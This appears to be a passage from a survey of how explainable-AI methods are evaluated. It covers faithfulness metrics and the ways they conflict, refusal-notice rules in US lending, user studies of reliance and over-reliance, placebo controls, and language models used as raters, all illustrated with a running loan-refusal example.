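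*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a more recent theorem: when features nearly duplicate each other, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The proof checker Lean has verified the proof. If the lender's two credit files always agreed in the training data, one training run might produce a model that uses only the first file, and the next a model that uses only the second. A faithful ranking would have to change between the two models, so it could not be stable. The lender can avoid the problem by treating the files as a single factor, "missed payments", instead of ranking them against each other.

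### Testing the tests

Metrics for explanations need testing too. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2019), Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues used psychologists' methods for checking whether raters agree. They treated each of 10,000 test photographs as a rater that ranked several kinds of heatmap by how the model's confidence fell as pixels were replaced. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The highest value in the study was 0.48, and researchers often regard values below 0.65 as unreliable.

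Low agreement between photographs does not prove that a metric is bad, since one method may really work better on frogs than on ships. When the researchers replaced the least relevant pixels first, the ranking of methods reversed, and a simple edge detector that ignores the model came out among the best. This result is harder to explain without faulting the metric. The study used one network and one dataset, and Tomsett and colleagues conclude only that such metrics can be unreliable.

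In *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024) trained decision trees on two sets of 52,000 artificial images, so they could read the explanation of each output from the tree. They then scored these supposedly perfect explanations with four metrics, including infidelity. Even the best metric was 30% away from a perfect score, and they concluded that current metrics are not reliable enough for real use.

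This conclusion depends on what counts as a perfect explanation. The researchers defined it as the pixels the tree had checked to reach an output, weighted by a measure used in building the tree. Suppose the loan model were a tree that checks the first credit file (A), checks the second (B) only if the first is clean, and then checks debt (C). The tree would never check B for the refused applicant, so the "perfect" explanation would be A and C. But removing A sends the applicant to the check on B, and the score stays at 0.8. A removal test would therefore rate the explanation lower, and that rating would accurately reflect the effect of removing A.

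*Towards an Evaluation Framework for Explainable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025), which concerns health applications, takes the strict view and excludes existing post-hoc fidelity metrics because nobody has validated them. It still accepts a measure of stability, although an unfaithful explanation can also be stable.

A less demanding way to check a metric is to measure its diagnosticity, which *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) defines as the probability that it scores the more faithful of two explanations higher:

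D(F) = P( u scores above v on metric F | u is more faithful than v )

*Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) compared explanations from real methods with random ones, and found that sufficiency and comprehensiveness told them apart better than the other metrics did. This is a minimal test, but a metric that fails it is of little use.

*DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026), the most extensive recent comparison, is more encouraging. It tested 13 explanation methods with 17 metrics on models that read documents such as forms and receipts. Five measures of faithfulness, including sufficiency, ranked the methods in similar orders. Two others were useless for comparing the methods in this setting, because monotonicity, which can only be 0 or 1, was nearly always 0, and a version of infidelity with a noisy baseline gave nearly every method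 almost the same score.

The metrics may have agreed partly because they all used the same baselines and the same grouping of features. The methods used them too, which probably helped occlusion, which ranked first overall, because it removes features much as the metrics do. Even when metrics agree on a ranking, the best method may not be good enough. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation metrics, finds that few of them come with a threshold for good quality.

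### Three choices inside every test

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, offer a way to find out exactly where two tests differ. They break a test into three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, how to assess the model's output on each, and how to combine the assessments into one number. In symbols,

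faithfulness(e) = 𝒜 over ω ~ ν of [ ℓ(ω; s) ]

where e is the explanation, s is the model's score, ν selects the comparisons ω, ℓ assesses each comparison, and 𝒜 combines the results. The paper rewrites eight existing tests in this form without changing how any of them ranks explanations. For the refused applicant, four tests look like this:

| Test | Comparisons | Assessment | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
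| Infidelity, one feature at a time | The applicant without A, without B and without C | Squared gap between predicted and observed change | Mean |
| Infidelity, all features together | An applicant with none of the features | Squared gap between predicted and observed change | Mean of one result |
| Comprehensiveness | The applicant without the features in the rationale | How far the score falls | One result |
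| Sufficiency | An applicant with only the features in the rationale | How well the score holds up | One result |

The two infidelity tests differ only in their comparisons, so the engineer can choose the one whose comparison suits the task. A loan officer who wants to know what would happen if one disputed entry were removed needs the one-at-a-time comparison. For that officer, (0, 0, 0.2) is correct because clearing either missed payment alone changes nothing. Someone accounting for the whole rise from 0.1 to 0.8 needs shares that add up to 0.7, as the Shapley values do.

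Neither comparison suits an applicant who wants to know whether missed payments or debt mattered more. A better test would remove both missed payments together and the debt separately. Under that test, the Shapley values have an infidelity of 0, and (0, 0, 0.2) has an infidelity of 0.125.

Shanklin and colleagues also prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can conflict on a single output. They construct a model with four yes-or-no features and compare three attributions for the same output, each of which scores best on a different test. Adding a feature never lowers this model's score, so the conflict does not depend on the model behaving strangely.

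They conclude that faithfulness is "incompletely specified". On their account, all eight tests require an explanation to make an accurate claim about the model's behaviour. But that claim is often unstated. The rationale {A, B} could mean that the refusal depends on the missed payments, or that the missed payments are enough for a refusal. Comprehensiveness tests the first claim, and sufficiency tests the second. Which claim matters depends on how the explanation will be used.

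The framework covers feature attributions and rationales for a fixed model. It does not cover tests that change the model, such as ROAR.

### A refusal notice under US law

Shanklin and colleagues use adverse action notices, in which US lenders state their principal reasons for refusing credit, to show how a real setting can narrow these choices. The 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act created this duty, and Regulation B sets out the details. Under the regulation's official interpretation, the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and the lender may not leave out a principal reason. The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and may choose how to select the reasons.

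The regulator, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, said in 2022 that this duty applies in full to complex algorithms. It withdrew that guidance in 2025 and changed other parts of Regulation B in 2026, but the notice requirements, the statute and the official interpretation the paper relies on remain in place.

Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a procedure for choosing the reasons, and the bank later applied for a patent on it. The procedure has four steps:

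1. Group related features into factors that an applicant can understand, such as credit history.
2. Choose a reference profile that the lender would approve.
3. Use baseline Shapley values to divide the difference between the applicant's score and the reference score among the factors. The score here is the log-odds of default, a rescaled probability.
4. Name the factors with the largest shares as the principal reasons.

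Shanklin and colleagues show that the bank's procedure amounts to a faithfulness test. The test replaces groups of the applicant's factors with the reference values, weighting each group as in the Shapley formula. For each replacement, it records how far the score falls and what fraction of the notice's reasons were replaced. The result is the correlation between the two. For notices of a fixed length, this test ranks every possible notice exactly as the bank's procedure does.

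An engineer has good grounds for choosing a reference profile close to the line between approval and refusal. A notice explains why the lender refused someone rather than approving them, and one of the official examples compares against applicants who only just passed. Notices are also meant to help people see where they fell short. The bank's procedure allows such a reference, but its published illustration uses a much stronger applicant, at a favourable 75th percentile on every feature. In the loan model, the reference close to the line would be the applicant with high debt only, so the notice would not give debt as a reason for refusal.

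How to explain factors that act together remains an open question. In the paper's example, a short credit history and high use of available credit raise the log-odds by 4, but only when both are present. Late payments add 3 and recent credit applications add 2.5. Shapley values assign 2 to each of the two joint factors, so a notice that gives two reasons names late payments and credit applications. Correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either of the named factors. If the record of credit use were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

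Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would fix this example, but in the lender's refusal it would omit both missed payments from the notice. Shanklin and colleagues ask a lender that uses Shapley shares to justify letting shares of a joint effect decide which reasons an applicant sees. They propose no general rule and leave the bank's choices of assessment and combination for future work.

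### Unreliable tests and unsettled questions

Tests can disagree because a metric is unreliable or because faithfulness is incompletely specified. The two infidelity results for the loan model are exact answers to different questions, so improving the metric would not make them agree. But a metric that gives every method nearly the same score is unreliable for any purpose, as is a test on which an edge detector scores better than explanations of the model. Other cases are harder to classify. In Tomsett and colleagues' experiments, replacing pixels with an average colour produced different rankings from replacing them with random colours, although both were meant to remove the same information. Shanklin and colleagues accept that such a choice could be a source of error or part of the question, depending on the setting.

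A supplier could also exploit this view by trying several tests and then justifying the one with the most flattering result. An auditor should therefore ask for the three choices and the reasons for them in writing before anyone sees the results. The framework makes a bad justification easier to spot, but nobody has yet shown that auditors who use it reach the same decisions.

An engineer with conflicting results can first check the tests by repeating each one with new random samples and adding explanations known to be bad, such as random features or the debt letter. If a test's result changes between samples, or the bad explanations score well, the engineer should drop or repair that test. If sound tests still conflict, the engineer should write down the claim the explanation conveys to its audience and choose the comparisons, assessment and combination that fit that claim.

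For the lender's refusal letter, the claim might be "You would have got the loan if both files had been clean, and not otherwise." There are seven ways to clear one or more of the applicant's three features, so the engineer can compare the claim with the model's decision in each case. This claim is correct in all seven. A claim that the debt was the only reason for refusal would be correct in three, and a claim that the first file was the only reason would be correct in five.

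The lender should require a correct prediction in every case instead of averaging the results. An average of five out of seven, or 71%, might look acceptable, but an applicant who cleared only the first file would be refused again. With a larger model, the lender could test only a sample of the possible changes, and the sample should include the changes an applicant is most likely to try.

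## How is an explanation tested with people?

The claim in the lender's refusal letter is correct for every change an applicant could make, but an applicant may still misread it and start paying off the debt. The lender can find out whether applicants misread the letter only by testing it with people. Such a test can measure what people think of an explanation, what they understand from it, or how well they do a task with it. A good result on one measure doesn't guarantee a good result on the others.

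### Questionnaires about satisfaction and trust

Questionnaires are the cheapest way to test an explanation with people. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) proposed a satisfaction scale on which users, after working with a system, rate how far they agree with eight statements. In the version in *Features of Explainability* (2022), one statement is that the explanation "lets me judge when I should trust and not trust the app".

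Researchers who did not build the system use a separate checklist to assess the "goodness" of an explanation, such as its clarity and precision. An explanation can do well on the checklist and still leave users unsatisfied because it does not help with their task. *Measures for explainable AI* (2023), a later journal version by Hoffman's team, also covers users' curiosity. Asking people why they wanted an explanation, such as whether the system surprised them, can show engineers which behaviour needs explaining.

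The evidence for the satisfaction scale is modest. At a DARPA meeting, 35 people judged whether each statement belonged in the scale. Eight students and junior researchers then used it to rate good and bad explanations of things like cruise control. The good explanations averaged 42.75 points and the bad ones 30. The difference was large but only marginally significant with so few raters. The bad explanations were sparse and contained irrelevant details and some errors. The test did not include a fluent, relevant but false explanation, so the lender's debt letter might score well.

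The trust scale has a different problem because one of its statements is that the user can count on the app to be correct all the time. Anyone who strongly agrees with this about a fallible system is mistaken, so designers should not aim for the highest possible score. Raees and Papangelis (2026) add in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that people's behaviour may not match their trust. People may trust a system because it agrees with them, or rely on one they distrust because they have to.

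### What people have understood

A person's mental model is their understanding of how a system works. Hoffman's team compares several ways of bringing it to light.

| Test | What the participant does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking aloud | Describes their reasoning during the task | Transcripts take a long time to analyse |
| Retrospection | Describes their reasoning afterwards | People overestimate how well they understand complex systems |
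| Diagram | Draws how the system works | Drawing takes time |
| Nearest neighbour | Picks the description closest to their own view | People overestimate their understanding here too |
| Glitch detection | Finds mistakes in an explanation | Someone has to plant the mistakes |
| Prediction | Says what the system will do next, and why | The result depends on the choice of cases |

Researchers can score a participant's free description by breaking an expert's account into parts and counting how many the participant mentions. For example, an expert account of cruise control contained ten concepts, seven relations between them and six complete statements. Counting these parts measures only completeness, so researchers also need to count the false statements that the participant adds.

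Hoffman and colleagues recommend using more than one test. They cite a study in which people with better diagrams did not make better predictions, and another in which operators controlled a simulated industrial process well despite misunderstanding it. They suggest that 10 to 12 representative participants are enough for the interviews.

Prediction tests are common in explainability research because they give a simple score, simulatability. Researchers use both forward simulation and counterfactual simulation, in which participants predict how changing the input will affect the output.

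The loan model shows why the choice of test cases matters. It refuses six of the eight possible applicants, so a participant who has learned nothing and always answers "refuse" is right 75% of the time. A participant who has learned the true rule gets all eight right, while one who believes the debt letter and predicts refusal whenever debt is high gets four. The lender should therefore test equal numbers of refusals and acceptances, so that constant guessing scores 50%.

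Participants should also predict the model's decision without seeing an explanation of that case, because the explanation can reveal the decision. A letter that begins "We refused your loan because" does this. Studies usually show explanations while participants learn about the model, then remove them for the test.

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) describes a study with a training phase of this kind. Some participants saw the model's predictions with explanations, and others saw the predictions alone. A third group saw heatmaps that contained no information about the model, to check whether any added picture made people pay more attention. This group was worse at predicting the model's output than the group that saw no explanations.

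### Accuracy, time and workload on the real task

A real task has a goal other than understanding the model, such as deciding whether to approve a loan. The main measure is joint accuracy, the share of correct final decisions that people make with the AI system's help. Researchers also measure how much time and workload the explanation adds. They usually measure workload by asking people how mentally demanding the task was.

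Decision time is hard to interpret by itself. A loan officer who decides in half the time when shown an explanation may have understood the case sooner or stopped checking it, so the lender also needs to know whether the officer still catches the model's mistakes.

### Measuring reliance

The simplest measure of reliance is how often people accept the system's output. This rate is misleading because it combines acceptance of correct outputs, which is desirable, with acceptance of wrong ones, which is over-reliance. The opposite mistake, rejecting a correct output, is under-reliance.

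Suppose loan officers review 100 applications with the help of a model that gets 80 right and 20 wrong. Each decision is a yes or no, so an officer who rejects a wrong output decides correctly.

| Measure | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs accepted, out of 80 | 72 | 76 |
| Wrong outputs accepted, out of 20 | 6 | 18 |
| All outputs accepted, out of 100 | 78 | 94 |
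| Correct final decisions, out of 100 | 86 | 78 |

With the explanation, acceptance rises from 78% to 94%, but 12 of the 16 extra acceptances are of wrong outputs, so joint accuracy falls from 86% to 78%. A team that measured only acceptance would call the explanation a success. The model alone is right 80% of the time, so the lender would now do slightly better to follow it without any officers.

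These totals do not show whether the model changed anyone's mind. Researchers can find out by asking people to decide once before they see the output and again afterwards. Raees and Papangelis found this two-step procedure in 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed. It makes two further measures possible, which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) uses alongside simpler ones:

relative AI reliance = (wrong first answers corrected after correct advice) / (all wrong first answers followed by correct advice)

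relative self-reliance = (correct first answers kept despite wrong advice) / (all correct first answers followed by wrong advice)

Suppose the officers' first decisions were right for 60 of the 80 applications that the model got right, and for 15 of the 20 that it got wrong. Without the explanation, they corrected 12 of their 20 mistakes after correct advice, a relative AI reliance of 0.60, and kept 14 of their 15 correct answers despite wrong advice, a relative self-reliance of 0.93. With the explanation, they corrected 16 of the 20 mistakes (0.80) but kept only 2 of the 15 correct answers (0.13).

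The first decisions also show that, in each condition, five of the wrong outputs the officers accepted matched mistakes they had already made. If the researchers had not recorded those decisions, they would have counted these five as over-reliance. For numerical answers, *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes weight of advice, a measure of how far people move from their own answer towards the AI's. An officer who estimates a 10% risk of default, sees the model's estimate of 30% and settles on 25% has moved three quarters of the way.

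However, asking people for a decision before they see the model's output can change the behaviour that researchers want to measure. People who have committed to an answer have a reason to think when the model disagrees with them. If the lender's officers will see the output immediately at work, the study should include a group that also sees it immediately.

### Designing a study for the lender

If the lender wants to know whether an explanation helps loan officers decide when to override the model, the study's participants should be loan officers. Members of the public may not notice a suspicious credit entry, and they do not have an officer's experience or workload. Yet 20 of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review used lay people, with an average of about 309 participants per study.

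Experts are harder to recruit. Wagner and Schlippe (2026), in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, cite a review of medical imaging studies that averaged only 8.3 participants, and aimed to recruit at least 30 medical professionals themselves. But *Fool Me Once?* (2024) had 85 clinical participants. For each type of explanation, they saw 20 chest X-rays with the patient's context and a finding suggested by an AI system, and said whether they agreed with the finding. The researchers judged an explanation by whether it helped participants tell correct suggestions from wrong ones. They also told participants that each type came from a different AI model, so that experience with one would not affect trust in the next.

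The task needs known answers, which are hard to get in lending because nobody learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. One solution is to use old applications with errors that staff later corrected. For instance, the model may have refused someone because both credit files contained the same mistaken missed payment. The officers would see the original files and any evidence available at the time.

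The lender should then assign officers at random to four conditions, and also calculate how accurate the model would have been without them.

| Condition | What it helps to rule out |
|---|---|
| No AI | Officers would have done just as well by themselves |
| AI output only | The output produced the benefit, and the explanation added nothing |
| AI output with a placebo explanation | Any plausible text or picture would have had the same effect |
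| AI output with the real explanation | (This is the condition under test) |
| Model without officers (calculated) | The officers' review makes decisions no better, or even worse |

Shymanski, Brue and Sen argue in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) that testing an explanation only against no explanation is flawed, because almost any explanation that is not obviously false will raise satisfaction. In *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), they describe an earlier study in which placebo explanations, which look real but contain no useful information about the case, strongly increased people's agreement with an AI classifier.

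One way to make a placebo is to give each case the explanation for another, randomly chosen case. The lender should choose among similar applicants, because officers would immediately notice a letter about debts that the applicant does not have. The lender also has to keep the condition with no explanation, because a real explanation could do better than a harmful placebo without helping. The uninformative heatmaps, for example, made people worse at predicting the model's output.

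The study also needs enough wrong outputs. If the model is 95% accurate and each officer sees 20 ordinary cases, the average officer sees one mistake. With 30 officers in each condition, a rise in over-reliance from 30% to 45% would mean four or five more wrong outputs accepted, which could easily be chance. If each officer saw six mistakes, the same rise would mean 27 more accepted out of 180, which would be much easier to detect, although the analysis must allow for some officers being more trusting than others.

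Adding mistakes may make the measured over-reliance too low, because officers who see the model fail often will probably become more suspicious than they would be at work. The lender could place some of the mistakes late in the session, after a long run of correct outputs, and compare how officers respond to those and to the early ones.

An explanation can be wrong when the output it explains is correct, and the reverse. According to Raees and Papangelis, one extension of the reliance measures covers both cases. The lender would test the first by including some correct refusals that come with the debt letter. An officer who accepts such a refusal has made the right decision but may give the applicant the wrong reason.

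The design checklist in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022) adds a pilot study, a fixed script that gives participants no accidental hints, and preregistration. Preregistration means publishing the planned measures and analysis before the study, so that researchers cannot try many measures and report only those with favorable results.

### When preferences and easier tasks mislead

Researchers often replace the real task with a proxy task, such as predicting the model's output, or ask people which explanation they prefer. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, tested whether these methods lead to the same conclusions as the real task.

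Participants saw photographs of 24 meals. The question for each was whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of its nutrients. A simulated AI system was set up to answer correctly for 18 meals and incorrectly for the other six. It explained its answers either by showing four photographs of meals it had classed as similar or by listing the main ingredients it had recognised.

In the proxy experiment, 183 people predicted what the system would decide. In the other experiment, 102 people judged the fat content themselves. Of these, 65 saw the system's recommendations with explanations, 19 saw only the recommendations and 18 had no AI help.

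| Result | Similar meals | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy task: average trust, out of 5 | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Proxy task: correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| Real task: average trust, out of 5 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Real task: correct answers when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Real task: correct answers when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

On the proxy task, people trusted explanations that showed similar meals more than lists of ingredients, and 62% preferred them. On the real task, 63% preferred the lists of ingredients. A team that used the proxy task to predict what users would like would therefore have chosen the wrong design.

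During the real task, people preferred and trusted the ingredient lists, but were much worse at noticing the system's mistakes with them than with the other explanation. Asking people for their opinions at that stage would therefore not have solved the problem. Accuracy on the proxy task did not reveal this difference either, because it was the same for both explanations.

Buçinca and colleagues suspect that mental effort explains the difference. People cannot predict a system's output without studying its explanation, so a proxy task forces them to pay attention. On the real task, they can skip a demanding explanation and accept the recommendation. The experiments did not test this idea directly, but it fits a follow-up in which 11 people did the real task while thinking aloud. Eight of them preferred the similar meals, as people had on the proxy task, perhaps because having to talk made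 them study the explanations. Thinking aloud is therefore a good way to learn how people interpret an explanation, but it doesn't reliably measure how much they will rely on it at work.

The participants were online workers judging photographs of food, and the AI system was simulated, so their particular preferences may not carry over to lending. However, the researchers repeated both experiments with nearly the same design and got the same main results. The experiments are good evidence that the shortcuts can fail, but not that they always do. A proxy task is still useful for finding out whether people can understand an explanation.

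### How often researchers test with people

In the most recent count, Moshkovitz and colleagues found user studies in 11% of papers from leading machine-learning conferences. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) reports a much lower figure, 0.7%, from a broader search. Of the 18,254 papers on explainable AI in that search, 253 used terms in their titles or abstracts that suggested tests with people. Suh, Hurley and colleagues read these and found that 128 had tested an explanation with people.

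That figure is probably too low. The search terms included phrases such as "user evaluation" and "human experiment", but not "user study", and the search missed any paper that mentioned its participants only in the main text. Suh and colleagues point out that even if the true number were ten times higher, only 7% of papers would have tested their explanations with people.

Many of the 128 studies were also weak. Thirteen did not report how many people took part, and some had only two or three experts. Others tested students instead of the pilots or doctors who would use the system. Many asked little more than whether people found the method explainable, or compared it with an obviously worse explanation.

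An evaluation can be called "human-centred" even if nobody took part in it. Oliva and Lago-Fernández use the term for comparing explanations with a list of emotionally charged words and with image regions that people had marked earlier. This measures plausibility, since nobody used the explanations for a task.

Small expert studies can still reveal problems that a large survey cannot, such as a confusing display. Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues (2026), in *XALIGN*, built a display that shows a model's decision rules beside its attributions from three methods, so that users can look for places where the explanations contradict one another or established knowledge in their field. Three specialists tried it and found it useful for identifying influential features and avoiding over-trust, but the one with no background in explainable AI had more trouble connecting the rules with the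 attributions. Their view that the display helps avoid over-trust is only an opinion until someone gives users wrong outputs and counts how many they accept.

### Can language models replace the participants?

Language models could make these studies much cheaper, since they can rate thousands of explanations without fatigue. *XAI-ARENA* (Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues, September 2026) is the most extensive attempt so far. It used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to rate explanations from five common methods, including SHAP, LIME and counterfactuals. The model played four roles: a machine-learning developer, a data scientist, a manager and an end user with no technical background. In each role, it gave scores from 1 to 7 on eight qualities, such as clarity, faithfulness and actionability (how well an explanation helps someone take the right next step). The study collected 138,016 scores.

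To compare the model's ratings with people's, the researchers recruited 48 participants online. Each rated six explanations of two models' predictions about whether one telephone customer would leave. The main comparison used the four text-only explanations, each rated on eight qualities, which gave 32 pairs of average scores. The rank correlation between people's scores and the model's was 0.693, where 1 would mean that both sets had the same order. The scores differed by 0.87 points on average.

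This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because it reflects differences between the qualities being rated as well as differences between explanations. GPT-5.4's ratings of all the text-only explanations in the study averaged 5.70 for clarity and 2.89 for actionability. If people also tend to rate explanations higher for clarity than for actionability, the correlation will be high even if the model cannot identify the best of the four explanations.

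The correlations for single qualities are closer to what an engineer needs, but they varied widely. People and the model ranked the four explanations identically for simplicity and transparency. The correlation was 0.2 for trust calibration (whether an explanation helps people trust the AI system the right amount) and −0.894 for actionability, where the model's ranking was nearly the reverse of people's. The researchers acknowledge that with only four explanations, any of these results could be due to chance.

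The comparison also did not test whether GPT-5.4 playing a given role, such as a manager, agrees with real people in that role, because the researchers averaged the model's scores over all four roles and compared them with the average for all participants. Different language models did not always agree with one another either. On overall interpretability, GPT-5.4 correlated at 0.673 with Claude Opus 4.7 but only 0.183 with Mistral Small 4, and the correlation between Claude and Mistral was about zero.

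The faithfulness scores need the most caution. GPT-5.4 was given the explanation, the prediction and a description of the case, but it could not run the model being explained. It was also given the name of the explanation method, and the choice of method accounted for most of the variation in the faithfulness scores. SHAP scored highest and LIME lowest. The scores may therefore partly reflect how GPT-5.4's training data described each method. They agreed well with measures of stability but had almost no correlation with a deletion test (−0.127).

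A method that agreed perfectly with people's ratings would still only reproduce a questionnaire, and in the food experiment people gave higher ratings to the explanations with which they missed more mistakes. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues say their method does not replace human evaluation, and suggest using it to screen many explanations before testing a few with people. That seems reasonable for catching unclear wording, but a lender that screened for actionability might discard the letters that applicants would find most useful.

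Another approach is to have language models do the task instead of rating the explanation. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) asked two older models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, to judge how far off a forecast of household electricity use would be. The models were right 45.0% of the time without a written explanation, 47.9% with the real one and 45.8% with a placebo explanation taken from another week. None of these differences was significant. Both the real explanation and the placebo slightly raised the models' stated confidence.

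The same study included forecasts based on distorted data, which the models should have flagged as unreliable. The models flagged 30% of these forecasts without a written explanation and 15% with one. Lukassen and colleagues note that language models may not react as people do, so the lender cannot use the result to predict how its officers will behave. But the result is a reason to include some applications with corrupted or unusual data when the lender runs the study with real officers.

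## Do explanations improve what people do?

Experiments have compared the same AI outputs with and without explanations. The explanations helped some groups considerably, made little difference to others, and made some people less accurate. The clearest successes come from tasks in which people could use the explanation to check the output themselves.

### Developers looking for faults

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, planted six common problems in a dataset from the 1994 US census and watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company look for them. The model predicted who earned more than $50,000. Participants used either SHAP or a generalised additive model (GAM), an interpretable model that adds up a separate curve for each feature.

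On average, participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems, even though the researchers counted any sign of confusion or suspicion. For one problem, the researchers had changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, which produced a spike at that age in the charts, but only four people questioned it. One participant commented, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it." Only three noticed that two features both recorded education and so split the importance assigned to it, as the two credit files do in the loan model. Participants still rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

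In a follow-up survey of 197 practitioners, some saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. They were less confident in the model than the others, but they were no more likely to voice suspicions and considered it just as ready for deployment. People read the GAM's charts more accurately than SHAP's, which supports Rudin's preference for interpretable models.

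Neither study had a group without interpretability tools. *Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024) included one in a preregistered experiment with 119 practitioners. Those with only an ordinary programming notebook averaged 59% on five questions about the data and model, compared with 41% to 44% for those who also had one of four interpretability tools. The tool users spent three to five minutes on the questions, while the others spent about 20 minutes and more often wrote their own code and read the documentation. Interactive tools took more mental effort than static charts but did not improve accuracy.

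The researchers conclude that the charts encouraged people to settle for an answer that looked good enough. The test may exaggerate the harm, because each question included a wrong answer designed to look right from the charts. For at least one question, people without tools saw the chart only if they asked for a hint. The loss was slightly less than one correct answer out of five. Even so, the experiment is good evidence that a tool can replace a developer's own investigation instead of improving it.

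Finding a spurious cue, one that goes with the right answer in the training data but has nothing to do with the task, is harder still. An example is a hospital's tag in the corner of an X-ray. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested explanations on image classifiers trained to rely on planted cues. Heatmaps often highlighted a visible tag, but they also tended to highlight it when the model did not use it. A heatmap can highlight the tag only in images that contain it, so a developer has to suspect the tag already and choose the right images.

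The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. They answered on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table gives the median ratings for classifiers that relied on a planted cue.

| What participants saw | Not told about possible cues | Told about possible cues |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 4 | 4 |
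| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV concept scores | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had been warned about the possible cues and saw TCAV scores clearly rejected the faulty model. Among people who had not been warned, all three explanations lowered its median rating from 4 to 3. But unwarned people who saw training examples also gave a sound model a 3, so their doubts did not help them tell the two apart.

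*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some methods may reveal spurious cues the developer doesn't know about. It tests whether explanations of faulty models differ from those of sound models. A developer needs such a difference to notice the fault, but usually has no sound model to compare with.

More recent work gives developers a narrower task. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), computer science graduate students reviewed the concepts used by image classifiers and marked the spurious ones. These classifiers base their outputs on concepts that people can inspect, so a developer can judge each concept in turn instead of searching for an unknown fault. The study had only six sessions, and the students knew they were looking for spurious concepts.

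### Experts checking an AI system's output

The best evidence that explanations help comes from two preregistered experiments in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024). In the first, 48 Siemens factory workers each inspected 200 images of electronic products for defects, and in the second, 113 US radiologists each checked 50 chest X-rays for lung lesions. All participants saw the AI system's score from 0 to 100, and a randomly chosen group also saw a heatmap of the image regions that contributed to the score.

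Balanced accuracy, in the first row of the table, is the average of people's accuracy on images with a defect or lesion and their accuracy on images without one.

| Measure | Factory, score only | Factory, with heatmap | Radiology, score only | Radiology, with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Correct outputs followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
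| Wrong outputs overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

The factory workers improved on every measure and took no longer, at about five seconds per image. Nearly three quarters of those with heatmaps also did better than the AI system alone, which had a balanced accuracy of 95.6%. The radiologists became more accurate overall but overruled fewer of the AI's wrong outputs.

A short formula shows how accuracy and over-reliance can rise together. For yes-or-no decisions,

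change in accuracy = p·Δa − (1 − p)·Δb

Here p is the model's accuracy, Δa is the change in how often people accept correct outputs, and Δb is the change in how often they accept wrong ones. If the model is usually right, a modest rise in acceptance of correct outputs can outweigh a similar rise in acceptance of wrong ones. For the lender's imaginary loan officers in the previous section, the formula pΔa − (1 − p)Δb gives 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 60 = −8 percentage points.

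Neither experiment included a placebo heatmap or a plain box around the suspicious area. Unlike a score, a heatmap shows people where to look, so a box might have worked just as well. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence that showing people where to look improves their performance than that helping them understand the model does.

Bansal and colleagues got a much less favourable result in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020). About 100 online workers in each condition judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. Everyone with AI help saw the model's answer and its confidence. Some also saw an explanation, which was highlighted text for the reviews and a written argument for the logic questions.

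Explanations did not significantly improve overall accuracy on any of the three tasks. On beer reviews, people were 89% accurate when they saw the model's confidence and 88% accurate when they also saw highlights supporting its answer. Both groups were more accurate than the model alone (84%) and people without AI (82%). On beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the model's answer made people less accurate when the model was wrong. Highlights chosen by a person were not significantly better than automatic ones.

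Highlights can do better on other tasks. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses an experiment in which people tried to recognise deceptive texts, and finds that all three kinds of explanation reliably improved their accuracy. In *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?* (2025), people who saw highlights on single words often could not tell why the words mattered, so they ignored them or made up reasons, many of them wrong. Descriptions of broader language patterns led people to rely more selectively, but they still favoured patterns that matched their own beliefs, so their selective reliance was not necessarily more accurate.

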